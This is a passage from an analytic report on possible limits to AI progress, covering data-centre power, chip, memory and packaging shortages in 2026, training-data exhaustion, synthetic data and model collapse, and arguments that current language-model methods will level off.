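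Flexible use would be far cheaper. Ostrovsky reports that the grid could free 76 GW of spare capacity if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual energy use by 0.25%. This cut is equivalent to a complete shutdown for 22 hours a year. The 76 GW figure comes from a Duke University study, which also gives about 100 GW for somewhat deeper cuts. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, that much new data-centre capacity could connect without new power stations or grid upgrades. Ostrovsky adds that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. The chips in a training run wait for one another, so switching some off can stall the rest. A utility also has to be certain that the cut will happen on the day it needs it.

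### What money can't speed up

The cost argument is stronger for one buyer than for all buyers together. A company that pays double for a gas turbine can get it sooner, but another customer then waits longer, and the factory makes no more turbines that year. AI companies can outbid most other customers, but once they are bidding mainly against each other, higher prices add little power until manufacturers expand.

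Quickly improvised power supplies are also hard to repeat at scale. A 10 GW training run would need about 70 plants like the one xAI built in 122 days. That plant's turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods. Regulators may refuse to permit similar plants elsewhere, especially where rising electricity bills have turned residents against data centres. Looser rules would make permits easier to get, but they wouldn't increase the supply of transformers.

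Anthropic and Ostrovsky also draw different conclusions from the same history. US electricity demand grew by less than 1% a year for two decades. Anthropic concludes that the American energy system lacks recent experience with rapid growth and is poorly equipped for it. Ostrovsky is optimistic because supply stagnated only when demand did, and prices stayed roughly flat after inflation. Both can be right over different periods. Suppliers will probably respond to higher demand, but a response that takes five years is too late for a site due to open in 2028.

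A power shortage in one country can also move AI work abroad. A US energy advisory board has warned that some companies are considering foreign sites if American timelines don't improve, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates to have more computing power by January 2028 than any site has today. Such moves matter a great deal to American policy, but much less to whether AI progress stops worldwide.

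Even a freeze on new power wouldn't stop compute from growing, because companies could replace old chips with more efficient ones. With efficiency improving 40% a year and training runs getting 15% longer each year, the compute used in the largest run could still grow about 1.6-fold a year on the same power. That would be a severe slowdown from the present four- to fivefold, though newer chips might lessen it. S&P Global reports Nvidia's claim that its Vera Rubin platform delivers ten times the performance per watt of the previous generation, although each chip draws roughly twice as much power.

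### How to tell a delay from a ceiling

Reports of late data centres are common, and The Information says that gigawatts are coming online much more slowly than companies announced them. Stonepeak's *The Grid Can’t Wait and Neither Can America* reports that only about 5 GW of the 16 GW of US data-centre capacity due in 2026 was under construction. In the previous year, 26% of expected capacity fell behind schedule and companies quietly pushed back another 10%. Stonepeak invests in infrastructure, so it has an interest in the shortage. Its figures also aren't limited to AI data centres.

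If they are right, 36% of each year's planned capacity arrives a year late. If plans double every year, companies receive 64% of the current year's plan plus 36% of the previous year's plan, which was half as large. That adds up to 82% of the current plan (64% + 18%). Companies therefore receive 18% less than they planned each year, but the amount they receive still doubles annually.

A ceiling on power steadily widens the gap between the planned and actual size of the largest site. If the planned size doubles every ten months, a five-month delay leaves the actual site about 30% below plan, and that percentage stays constant. If growth stops altogether, the gap reaches 50% after ten months and 75% after twenty.

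Individual sites offer a better check than announcements. The table compares Epoch AI's forecasts from June 2026 with its estimates from late November for the five sites that now have the most computing power. It gives computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the computing power of all the AI chips at a site.

| Site | June forecast for late November | Late November estimate |
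|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,000,000 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 | 818,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | 1,000,000 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 740,000 | 769,000 |
| Total | 4,660,000 | 4,851,000 |

Four of the five are at or above the forecast, and so is the total. The exception, Prometheus, has hardly grown since May and is about three months behind on an expansion due in August. The AEP Ohio pause suggests that power may be the cause, but late chips or construction would produce the same figures.

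The table somewhat understates delays, because a site that slipped badly would not be among the five largest. One in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was due to reach 990,000 by 15 November and is missing from the list, so it is probably late, perhaps only by days. Even if it had no working chips, the six sites together would have 86% of the forecast capacity, which amounts to a few months' delay at the recent rate of growth. If there were a limit on electric power, several large sites would be stuck for a year while their owners had chips ready to install.

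### Training across several sites

The largest US power plant can generate about 7 GW, and by 2030 a single training run may need 10 GW. Developers can split the run across several data centres connected by fibre-optic cable, so that no single plant has to power all of it. Each site holds a copy of the model and processes its own part of every batch of text. The sites then exchange and combine the adjustments they have calculated for the model, and start the next batch with the same updated version.

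Distance adds little delay, since a signal crosses 1,000 kilometres of fibre in about five thousandths of a second. The amount of data has a larger effect. In a hypothetical case, a model with 5 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, produces 10 terabytes of adjustments per batch. A 10-terabit-per-second link takes eight seconds to send them. If the chips take 40 seconds to process a batch, this adds a fifth to the training time, or less if the software starts sending before the batch is finished.

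Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses. In October 2025, Epoch AI outlined a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before spreading runs so widely. Each of the dozen sites would need about 830 MW, roughly what Abilene's computing hardware can draw today. Companies would therefore not need a larger site than they have already built, but they would need a dozen of that size, with turbines and transformers for the full 10 GW.

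## Chips, memory and packaging

In 2026, many companies could not buy all the AI chips they wanted. The main parts of these chips come from a few manufacturers, most of which need years to add capacity.

### From lithography machine to server

Lithography machines use light to print the circuits of AI chips on silicon discs called wafers. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes machines that use it. These machines are scarce. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reports that Elon Musk may struggle to get enough of them for the Terafab, the giant chip factory he wants to build.

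Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90% of the most advanced wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used only about 12% of the world's advanced wafers in 2025. Much of the rest went into phones, PCs and network equipment, so a designer that needed more wafers could outbid other customers instead of waiting for a new factory.

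That reserve won't last long if AI keeps growing. If AI's use of advanced wafers doubles each year while total capacity grows by 20% each year, AI's share would rise from 12% to 56% in three years and 93% in four. A new factory takes two to three years to build. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). But the extra plant it announced in October for the 3-nanometre process, which Nvidia's next chips use, won't start mass production until the first half of 2028.

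TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, using a method called CoWoS that sets the processor and its memory side by side on a thin slice of silicon with dense wiring between them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. Using the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, TSMC's packaging capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years, from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. The shortage eased during 2025, which shows that a shortage of chip parts doesn't always take most of a decade to fix.

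Memory was the next limit. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the four designers used over 90% of it by value in 2025, so they could gain little more by outbidding other buyers. Micron put the HBM market at 18 billion dollars in 2024 and 35 billion in 2025, though higher prices may explain part of that growth. Each new chip also needs more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, more than double the H200's 141. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025.

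Memory makers can convert production lines from the ordinary memory that phones and computers use to HBM. But Samsung says that future generations of HBM will need larger pieces of silicon and more metal layers, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). A converted line therefore produces less HBM than it did ordinary memory. New factories take years to build. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026) reports that a $13 billion factory that SK Hynix is building should start up only in 2030.

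The finished chips go into servers, which also need networking gear, cooling and ordinary processors (CPUs). CPUs became scarce in 2026 because AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using other software, rely on them heavily. Morgan Stanley estimates that agents need one CPU for every AI chip, while chatbots need one for every twelve AI chips.

Even if every factory had spare capacity, an order would take months to become working compute. TSMC prints the processor about 16 weeks before the chip ships. In May 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install what it received, though it later cut this to weeks.

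### Why suppliers invest less than their customers

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle planned to invest more than $750 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2024. According to Hindustan Times, about 50 large suppliers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers and cooling equipment had raised their investment by only half and would spend less than a third as much as those five companies.

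Suppliers have more to lose if growth pauses. Suppose AI companies buy 100 chips in one year, 200 the next and 200 the year after. Their stock of chips keeps growing, but chip factories have to double their capacity for the second year and add none for the third. Their orders for new lithography machines therefore collapse even though chip sales have not fallen. A company that started building a factory in the second year would finish it when nobody needed it. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises this risk of later overcapacity for memory.

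Memory makers also profit from building cautiously when they have few competitors. SK Hynix had an operating margin of nearly 80% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Clubic's *Mauvaise nouvelle : la crise de la RAM va durer beaucoup*. A company that builds too much pays for the idle factory itself, while building too little mostly leaves its customers waiting and paying more.

This caution has eased a little. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown only about 5% to 9% a year. But its investment budget for 2026 is 60 to 64 billion dollars, roughly 50% more than in 2025, and it expects sales to grow 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Customers have also begun to take on some of the risk. Samsung has signed long-term agreements covering 60% to 70% of its capacity, and large buyers have reportedly offered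 to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and lithography machines. Because factories take so long to build, most of this money will add little supply before 2028.

### The shortage of 2026

AI companies were already rationing their services in the spring of 2026. In March, Anthropic began limiting access at busy times, and OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, to free up computing power. On 20 April, GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers for its programming assistant.

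Customers' use of AI was growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens processed had been growing about tenfold a year, while the number that the world's chips could produce with a model of fixed size had been growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply would almost triple each year.

The comparison is rough because nobody outside the companies knows how many of those tokens come from small models that need little compute. Newer chips also help more than you would expect from their raw speed. In November, Epoch AI estimated that capacity for agents' work had grown 4.6-fold in a year while computing power had grown 2.6-fold, both still well below tenfold.

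Some claims about the shortage are implausible. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google's AI Studio product, guessed in February that the gap between supply and demand was growing by a single-digit percentage every day, according to PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead* (2026). Even 1% a day compounds to 38-fold in a year, nearly four times the growth in demand.

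Rental prices are better evidence because customers pay them. The price of renting an H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, rose by about 30% between November 2025 and the following spring. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that it had reached $3.28 an hour by 7 September, 22% more than a month earlier. Rents for newer chips rose more. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives increases since January of 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200. These numbers come from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which used data from the trading platform Ornn.

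H100 prices also swing a lot. In mid-October, an index of actual rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The lower figure could mean the shortage had eased since September, or only that the two indexes cover different rentals.

In October Samsung said that the memory shortage would worsen in 2027 and continue into 2028, and that it had sold all its 2027 output of HBM4, the current generation of high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, according to TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026).

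Both companies benefit when worried customers sign long contracts, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. The contracts are stronger evidence, since fourteen large customers have committed to more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. The forecast for 2030 is much less convincing, because factories started now could be running by then.

### How laboratories outgrow the supply

The shortage has slowed the growth of AI compute but not stopped it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that new computing power was growing 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the rate was about sixfold. Epoch AI's earlier estimate that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 includes that surge, so it overstates current growth.

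Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July. Quarterly figures can jump when a new generation arrives. The total computing power of Google's own AI chips shipped by its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

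The leading laboratories' computing power has grown faster than the world's total stock of AI compute. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that OpenAI did this by taking a larger share, which reached 10% to 15% of the compute in operation by the end of 2025. Smaller developers, cloud customers and Instagram's recommendation systems use much of the rest. A laboratory can therefore grow without anyone making another chip. For example, in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from its competitor xAI.

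This can't go on indefinitely. Take a laboratory with 10% of the world's compute that grows fourfold a year while supply grows 2.5-fold. Its share is multiplied by 4 ÷ 2.5, or 1.6, every year:

10% → 16% → 26% → 41% → 66% → 105%

After five years, the laboratory would need more than the entire world's compute. Long before then, its compute growth would have to slow from fourfold a year towards 2.5-fold. Two such laboratories, each starting with 10% of the world's compute, would together reach the limit in about three and a half years.

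Epoch used a similar example in May, with supply growing threefold and the top two laboratories' share rising from 20% to about 80% within five years. The slower growth in the October figures brings that limit closer. The slowdown would probably be gradual, because each extra percentage point means outbidding a buyer who values the chips more.

Epoch doesn't expect progress to stop when this happens. Even if companies stopped increasing their spending on chips, the total stock would keep growing for years, and newer chips would do more for the same money. But the change would remove one of the main reasons the largest developers' compute has grown so quickly.

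### Are chips or power scarcer now?

In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power. In the spring of 2026, however, Ivan Chiam of the research firm SemiAnalysis told reporters that the industry did not have enough chips to fill the data centres then under construction.

Nadella and Chiam can both be right, because Nadella was describing one company's stock of chips and Chiam the whole industry about half a year later. In the meantime, companies had ordered a great deal of on-site power equipment. Once they had enough power for their next sites, chips would be the binding constraint.

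Rising rents alone can't settle which is scarcer, because customers rent chips that already have power. If electricity is short, fewer chips run and rents rise. If chips are short, the same thing happens. Other signs distinguish the two better:

| Sign | If power is scarcer | If chips are scarcer |
|---|---|---|
| Unused equipment | Chips wait in warehouses | Powered buildings stand partly empty |
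| Resale price of new chips | Falls as owners sell chips they can't use | Rises above the normal price |
| Old, inefficient chips | Owners replace them to free up power | Owners keep them running |
| Delivery times | Longer for turbines and transformers | Longer for memory and servers |

The evidence from old chips favours a chip shortage over a power shortage. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in the autumn of 2026 than in January. If new chips were easy to buy and only power was short, owners would have a strong reason to replace their A100s with chips that do far more work per watt. 정 likewise attributes the demand for H100s to companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer models. Contracts and installation costs also keep old chips in place, so this evidence is not decisive.

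The strongest evidence comes from TSMC, which said in October 2026 that it had checked its customers' finances, construction plans and power supply, and that demand for its chips still exceeded what it could make. It sent a team to the United States to inspect power supplies and data-centre construction, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027. It wants investors to believe that demand is strong, but it would be left with empty factories if it were wrong.

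Getting a gas turbine delivered can take longer than building a chip factory, but data-centre owners have other ways to get power. They have no similar way around a shortage of advanced chips. Musk's Terafab is unlikely to start production before 2028, and then only at a fraction of its planned size.

Chips are therefore probably scarcer than power worldwide in late 2026, and memory is probably the scarcest part. Power still delays individual sites, as it did for Meta in Ohio. The most direct test would be a count of idle chips or empty data centres, but nobody publishes one. Without it, new remarks like Nadella's from several large companies would be a good reason to change this ranking.

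The shortage is much clearer in China. Chinese companies will have up to 3.5 million AI chips available this year but want well over 5 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China. American export controls cause much of this shortage, so a political decision could end it without any new factories.

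The shortages of 2026 slow AI progress, but chips could halt it only if something interrupted production. TSMC is the most obvious weak point. It plans to build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years and only five or six abroad. A war or blockade could cut off most of the world's new AI chips at once, and no other company could replace them for years. AI companies could keep training models on the chips they already had, but their compute would almost stop growing.

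## Training data

The supply of human writing barely responds to demand, whereas a chipmaker can respond to a shortage by building another factory. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) put the growth of web text at 3% a year, while the compute developers use for pretraining grows fourfold each year.

### What it means to run out of text

A developer runs out of new text when its training set already contains nearly all the useful public text. It can train the next model on the same text, but the next training set can't be much larger.

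Nobody can count the text on the web directly, so researchers usually multiply the number of pages that search engines index by the average amount of text on a page, then adjust for junk and repeated use. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 500 trillion tokens corresponds to about 250 billion pages with 2,000 tokens each. If one page in five is worth keeping and a model can usefully train on each one four times, the usable stock is 400 trillion tokens. The share worth keeping and the number of repeats are the least certain figures, because people disagree about which text is good enough. In September 2025, Epoch put the stock of public human text at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens.

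Training sets for leading language models had been growing 2.7-fold a year. Starting from the 15 trillion tokens used for Meta's Llama 3 in 2024, they would reach 100 trillion in about two years at that rate and 1,000 trillion in a little over four. Epoch AI therefore found it plausible that developers would exhaust public text before 2027. A tenfold error in the estimated stock of public text would shift that date by only a little over two years. Companies rarely publish the size of their training sets, so it's unclear whether any has reached the limit.

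The usual scaling law shows what happens next. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain it as a sum:

prediction error = unavoidable error + error from too small a model + error from too little data

A developer without new text can still reduce the middle term by building a larger model. The last term doesn't change, so each increase in size helps less, and progress from pretraining slows but doesn't stop. Epoch AI concluded that data for training as a whole will probably last until 2030, because developers have other sources of data and can use their compute for other kinds of training.

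### Reading the same text again

The cheapest extra data is the text a developer already has. Ten passes over it cost ten times as much compute as one pass with the same model, and the later passes help less. A scaling law from 2023 assumed that the benefit of repetition fades to nothing but never becomes harmful. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of small models and found that it does become harmful, because a model eventually memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that apply to new text. The simplest version of their law adds a penalty:

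penalty = constant × extra passes × parameters ÷ unique tokens

Their more detailed version fits better, and in it the penalty grows faster than the number of passes. Beyond some point, compute is therefore better spent on a larger model and fewer passes. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute, the standard law predicted that 700 million parameters and ten passes would work best. The new one predicted 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which lowered perplexity from 20.4 to 17.7. Perplexity measures prediction error, and a value of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

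Developers can also make memorising harder. One method, weight decay, keeps pulling a model's parameters towards zero during training. Making it ten times stronger than usual cut the penalty by about 70%. Kim and colleagues added a second step, training several models separately and averaging their predictions. They estimate that standard training would need about five times as much text to match the best result this approach could reach with unlimited compute. Several models cost more to train and run than one, but the researchers compressed eight into a single model that kept 83% of the group's advantage.

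A third method takes less computation than the others but yields a smaller gain. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) supplemented ordinary training by having models predict text with some of the earlier tokens hidden. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, but the model had to process every batch twice.

If training sets would otherwise grow 2.7-fold a year, a fivefold saving in data postpones the shortage by about 20 months. The saving may also shrink at full scale. Kim and colleagues expect it to persist with more text, but they ran their main experiments on 200 million tokens, one 75,000th of Llama 3's training set. Xu and colleagues found that a shortage of text does more harm as models grow, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model is nearly 200 times the size of the largest model in these three studies.

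Better methods may further reduce the amount of data needed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of good data among the possible limits on AI speeding up its own development, but it also cites earlier work arguing that most improvements in methods have let models learn more from the same data. If that continues, data may never be what limits AI progress.

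### Images and video

Epoch AI estimates that images, audio and video might enlarge the public stock of training data tenfold or more, enough for training sets to keep growing until 2030. Training on a token takes about the same compute whether it comes from a film or a novel, so training a model of the same size on ten times as much data takes ten times the compute.

It's much less clear how much models would learn from those tokens. In 2025, models still did worse than people on questions about pictures, even questions simpler than the ones models could answer about text. An hour of traffic footage contains a lot of tokens but probably little that helps a model draft a contract. The tenfold estimate refers to the volume of data, and the gain for most office work is likely to be much smaller.

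### Text written by models

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models on mixtures of web text and two kinds of synthetic text. A model produced the first kind by rewriting web pages in clearer English or as questions and answers, and the second by writing new textbook chapters from keywords.

Models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone, at least on the larger training sets. Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of synthetic text, because the web text was unfiltered. Companies already clean their data, so they have less to gain from rewriting it.

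Synthetic data can take little compute to generate. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, compared with 6 for training on it. Kang and colleagues found that generators with more than about 8 billion parameters didn't necessarily produce better text. If an 8-billion-parameter model generates training data for a 400-billion-parameter model, generation adds less than 1% to the compute for each synthetic token, far less than the doubling Epoch expected in 2024.

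A more basic limit is that rewriting adds few facts that weren't in the original page or the generator's own training data, though it makes existing pages easier to learn from. It is therefore closer to a better way of repeating old text than to a new supply of text. In the experiments, larger models could also be trained on less rewritten text before their performance suffered.

### Model collapse

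Model collapse is the decline that can follow when models train on the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known experiment on it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They further trained a small language model from Meta, with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They then had it generate the 64 tokens following each 64-token block, producing an artificial training set as large as the original. They trained the next model on this set, used it to generate another, and repeated the process for several generations.

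The model trained on real articles had a perplexity of 34. Its successors, trained without any real articles, had perplexities 20 to 28 points higher, meaning they predicted text less well. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model produced an unrelated passage about something translated into more than 100 languages.

When each model learns only from a sample of the previous model's outputs, rare material disappears first. If a phrase makes up one in a million of a model's outputs, a sample of a million outputs has a 37% chance of missing it, in which case the phrase will be absent from the next model's training data. These chance losses accumulate over the generations until the models produce only the most common material.

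In a second version of the experiment, Shumailov and colleagues also gave each new model a random 10% of the original articles, and performance declined only slightly. *AI models collapse* is therefore evidence against training only on synthetic text, but weaker evidence against training on the mixtures of synthetic and original text that developers would use.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing training data with model-written text and adding that text to the existing data. The researchers trained small language models on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories, and each model wrote a new set of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, error rose with every generation. When they were added to all the earlier stories, error stayed level or fell. The larger training set alone doesn't explain this, because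 models trained on equally large but entirely synthetic sets still got worse, though more slowly.

A simplified mathematical model shows why. If each new training set replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error and the total grows without limit. If the sets accumulate, each new one is a smaller share of the data, and the nth generation adds 1/n² as much error as the first. Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, the total error stays below 1.65 times what the first generation added.

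These experiments are less realistic than they sound because even the "real" data was synthetic. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original children's stories. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with pictures of faces, keeping the real pictures slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

Theorists disagree about whether mixing human and synthetic data is enough to prevent model collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the same line of work shows that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt improvement. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes another objection, that accumulating data only delays the decline and developers may need fresh human data each time they train a model.

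The dispute over model collapse is partly about definitions. *Position* (2025), a critique of this research, counts eight, some of which conflict. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that a series of models avoids collapse if its error stays below some limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) says that a model has collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model can avoid collapse under the first definition but not the second. A developer that has already used all the natural text needs to know whether adding synthetic text is better than adding nothing.

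Kang and colleagues have the most relevant evidence on whether synthetic training data degrades models, and it's mixed. They saw no decline from rewritten pages, but mixtures with synthetic textbooks showed some of the patterns that the theory of model collapse predicts. They tested only one generation of models, with up to 3 billion parameters.

Model collapse could still become a nuisance because the web is filling up with unlabelled AI text. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the proposed remedies assume a developer controls how synthetic data enters training, knows which model wrote it, or has labels for it. Developers can fall back on copies of the web from before ChatGPT, but the amount of text in those copies is fixed.

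### Paid experts and tasks with checkable answers

Companies also pay people to write data, which takes mostly money rather than compute. If an expert writes 10,000 tokens a day for $500, a trillion tokens would cost $50 billion and a dataset the size of Llama 3's would cost $750 billion, so no company could replace the web this way.

In reinforcement learning, a small amount of expert work can produce a lot of training data. The expert writes a problem and a way to check the answer, and the model's scored attempts become the training data. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned to reason from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and solutions, which led to trillions of tokens of generated text. At the invented price above, 50 million tokens would cost $2.5 million.

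Compute costs much more. The model has to write out every attempt, and a computer may have to simulate the task and run a second model to grade the result. Hard problems take the most compute. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each, one correct solution takes 10 million tokens. At one success in a million attempts, it takes 10 billion. If the model never succeeds, it gets no correct example to learn from, however much compute the developer uses.

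It is unclear how far a model can improve by training on its own attempts. Epoch AI notes early evidence that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities a model already had from pretraining. *SynthSentry* cites research that reports limits to self-improvement and even reversals. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind are more optimistic in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They think that training on a model's own interactions, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome a shortage of good data "relatively smoothly".

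Experts can also supply knowledge that the web lacks, for example about a programming language with little public code. Developers can get more out of such specialist data by training on it repeatedly. Kim and colleagues trained several models this way on 4 billion tokens from a collection of mathematical text. Combined, the models did better than a single model trained in the ordinary way on all 73 billion tokens.

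### Where checking is slow or impossible

The best remaining argument for data as an obstacle is that many fields have no quick way to check an answer. A computer that tests a program in ten seconds can grade about three million programs a year, while a year-long experiment may test only one idea. Drug development is slower still, and Epoch AI points out that any drug approved through clinical trials by 2030 is already in development. For some questions, such as whether a company chose the right strategy, nobody ever finds out what would have happened under the alternative.

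Cost is a weaker obstacle than delay. If an expert takes half an hour and charges $50 to grade an answer, a million grades cost $50 million and keep about 250 people busy for a year. Large AI companies can afford that. They can't get the result of a ten-year trial sooner by spending more, although they can run many experiments at once and use measurements that others have already made. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from existing databases of experimental results, but many other kinds of molecules have no database as good.

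Developers can use a model to grade answers when no test exists. This is cheap, but a grader that misses the same errors as the model it grades will reward convincing mistakes. Skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to other work. For example, a model that has learned to find errors in its own proofs might also find them in a legal argument. How much these skills carry over probably matters more to AI progress than the amount of data on the web.

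If AI's gains in mathematics and programming carry over little to other fields, its progress should continue in those two and stall elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar possibility, in which AI improves at narrow research benchmarks but not at the broader tasks that most of the economy needs.

Genewein and colleagues list some of the most impressive recent work by AI systems, most of it in mathematics and computing, where a computer can check much of the output. The list includes a proof about the equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Many of the manuscripts have versions in Lean, a language in which software verifies each step of a proof. Almost the only entry from another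 field is a system that proposes new uses for existing drugs, and its proposals still need testing in the laboratory.

On Epoch's own office work, by contrast, the best models still fell short of its standard for employees. These results show that AI is further ahead in fields where answers can be checked, but not that it has stopped improving in the others.

The gap may also have other causes. Programming tools sell well, so companies have a commercial reason to concentrate on them, and AI researchers want better ones for their own work. The ECI wouldn't show whether a shortage of data is the cause, because it could keep rising on easily graded benchmarks while progress elsewhere stalled. A better test would be to give each new generation of models the same hard-to-check tasks and have experts grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If those scores stayed flat for a year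 despite companies' serious efforts to raise them, while mathematics and programming kept improving, a shortage of data would be the most likely explanation.

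## Limits of current methods and the supply of new ones

A developer with all the power, chips and data they want could still stop making progress. This obstacle often appears on lists as "algorithmic limits", a term that covers two worries. Current methods may level off, so that even a vastly larger training run would barely improve the model. Researchers may also take longer and longer to find better methods, even if the current ones keep working.

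### The case that current methods will level off

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing, is probably the best-known sceptic about language models. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which builds "world models". These learn from cameras and other sensors to predict what will happen next, and choose actions based on their predicted results. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that language models will probably become more useful for writing code, but that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all".

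That claim is about where current methods end up, so the ECI could rise for years without refuting it. LeCun has also stated it more strongly at some times than at others. In June 2026, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he said that better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way". Weeks later, Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported that he considers them a dead end. A dead end would eventually halt progress, while a slow path would at most slow it. LeCun isn't neutral, because his startup, AMI Labs, has raised just over a billion dollars on the premise that its competitors are on the wrong track.

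One of Yann LeCun's arguments is that language models don't understand the physical world. The Financial Express article *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* compares a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours because they already know what happens when a car hits a wall, with an AI agent, which needs millions of miles of simulated driving. A language model that learned an unfamiliar physical task from a few dozen hours of practice would refute this argument.

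Another argument concerns learning after deployment. A language model can use whatever text it has in view, but its parameters stay fixed after release, so it doesn't get better at a job by doing it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) points to a supply chain of firms that build practice environments, where models learn to use a web browser or Excel before release. He argues that this training would be pointless if models were close to learning as people do. The inference is suggestive, though companies might also pay for such training because customers want a model that works on its first day. The argument would be refuted if a model, after six months in one office and without any retraining by its developer, clearly outperformed a fresh copy with access to the same documents.

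Language models write one token at a time, and LeCun argues that their errors accumulate exponentially, according to Financial Express. If each step has a 0.01% chance of ruining the work, a model completes 1,000 steps 90% of the time, 10,000 steps 37% of the time, and 100,000 steps almost never.

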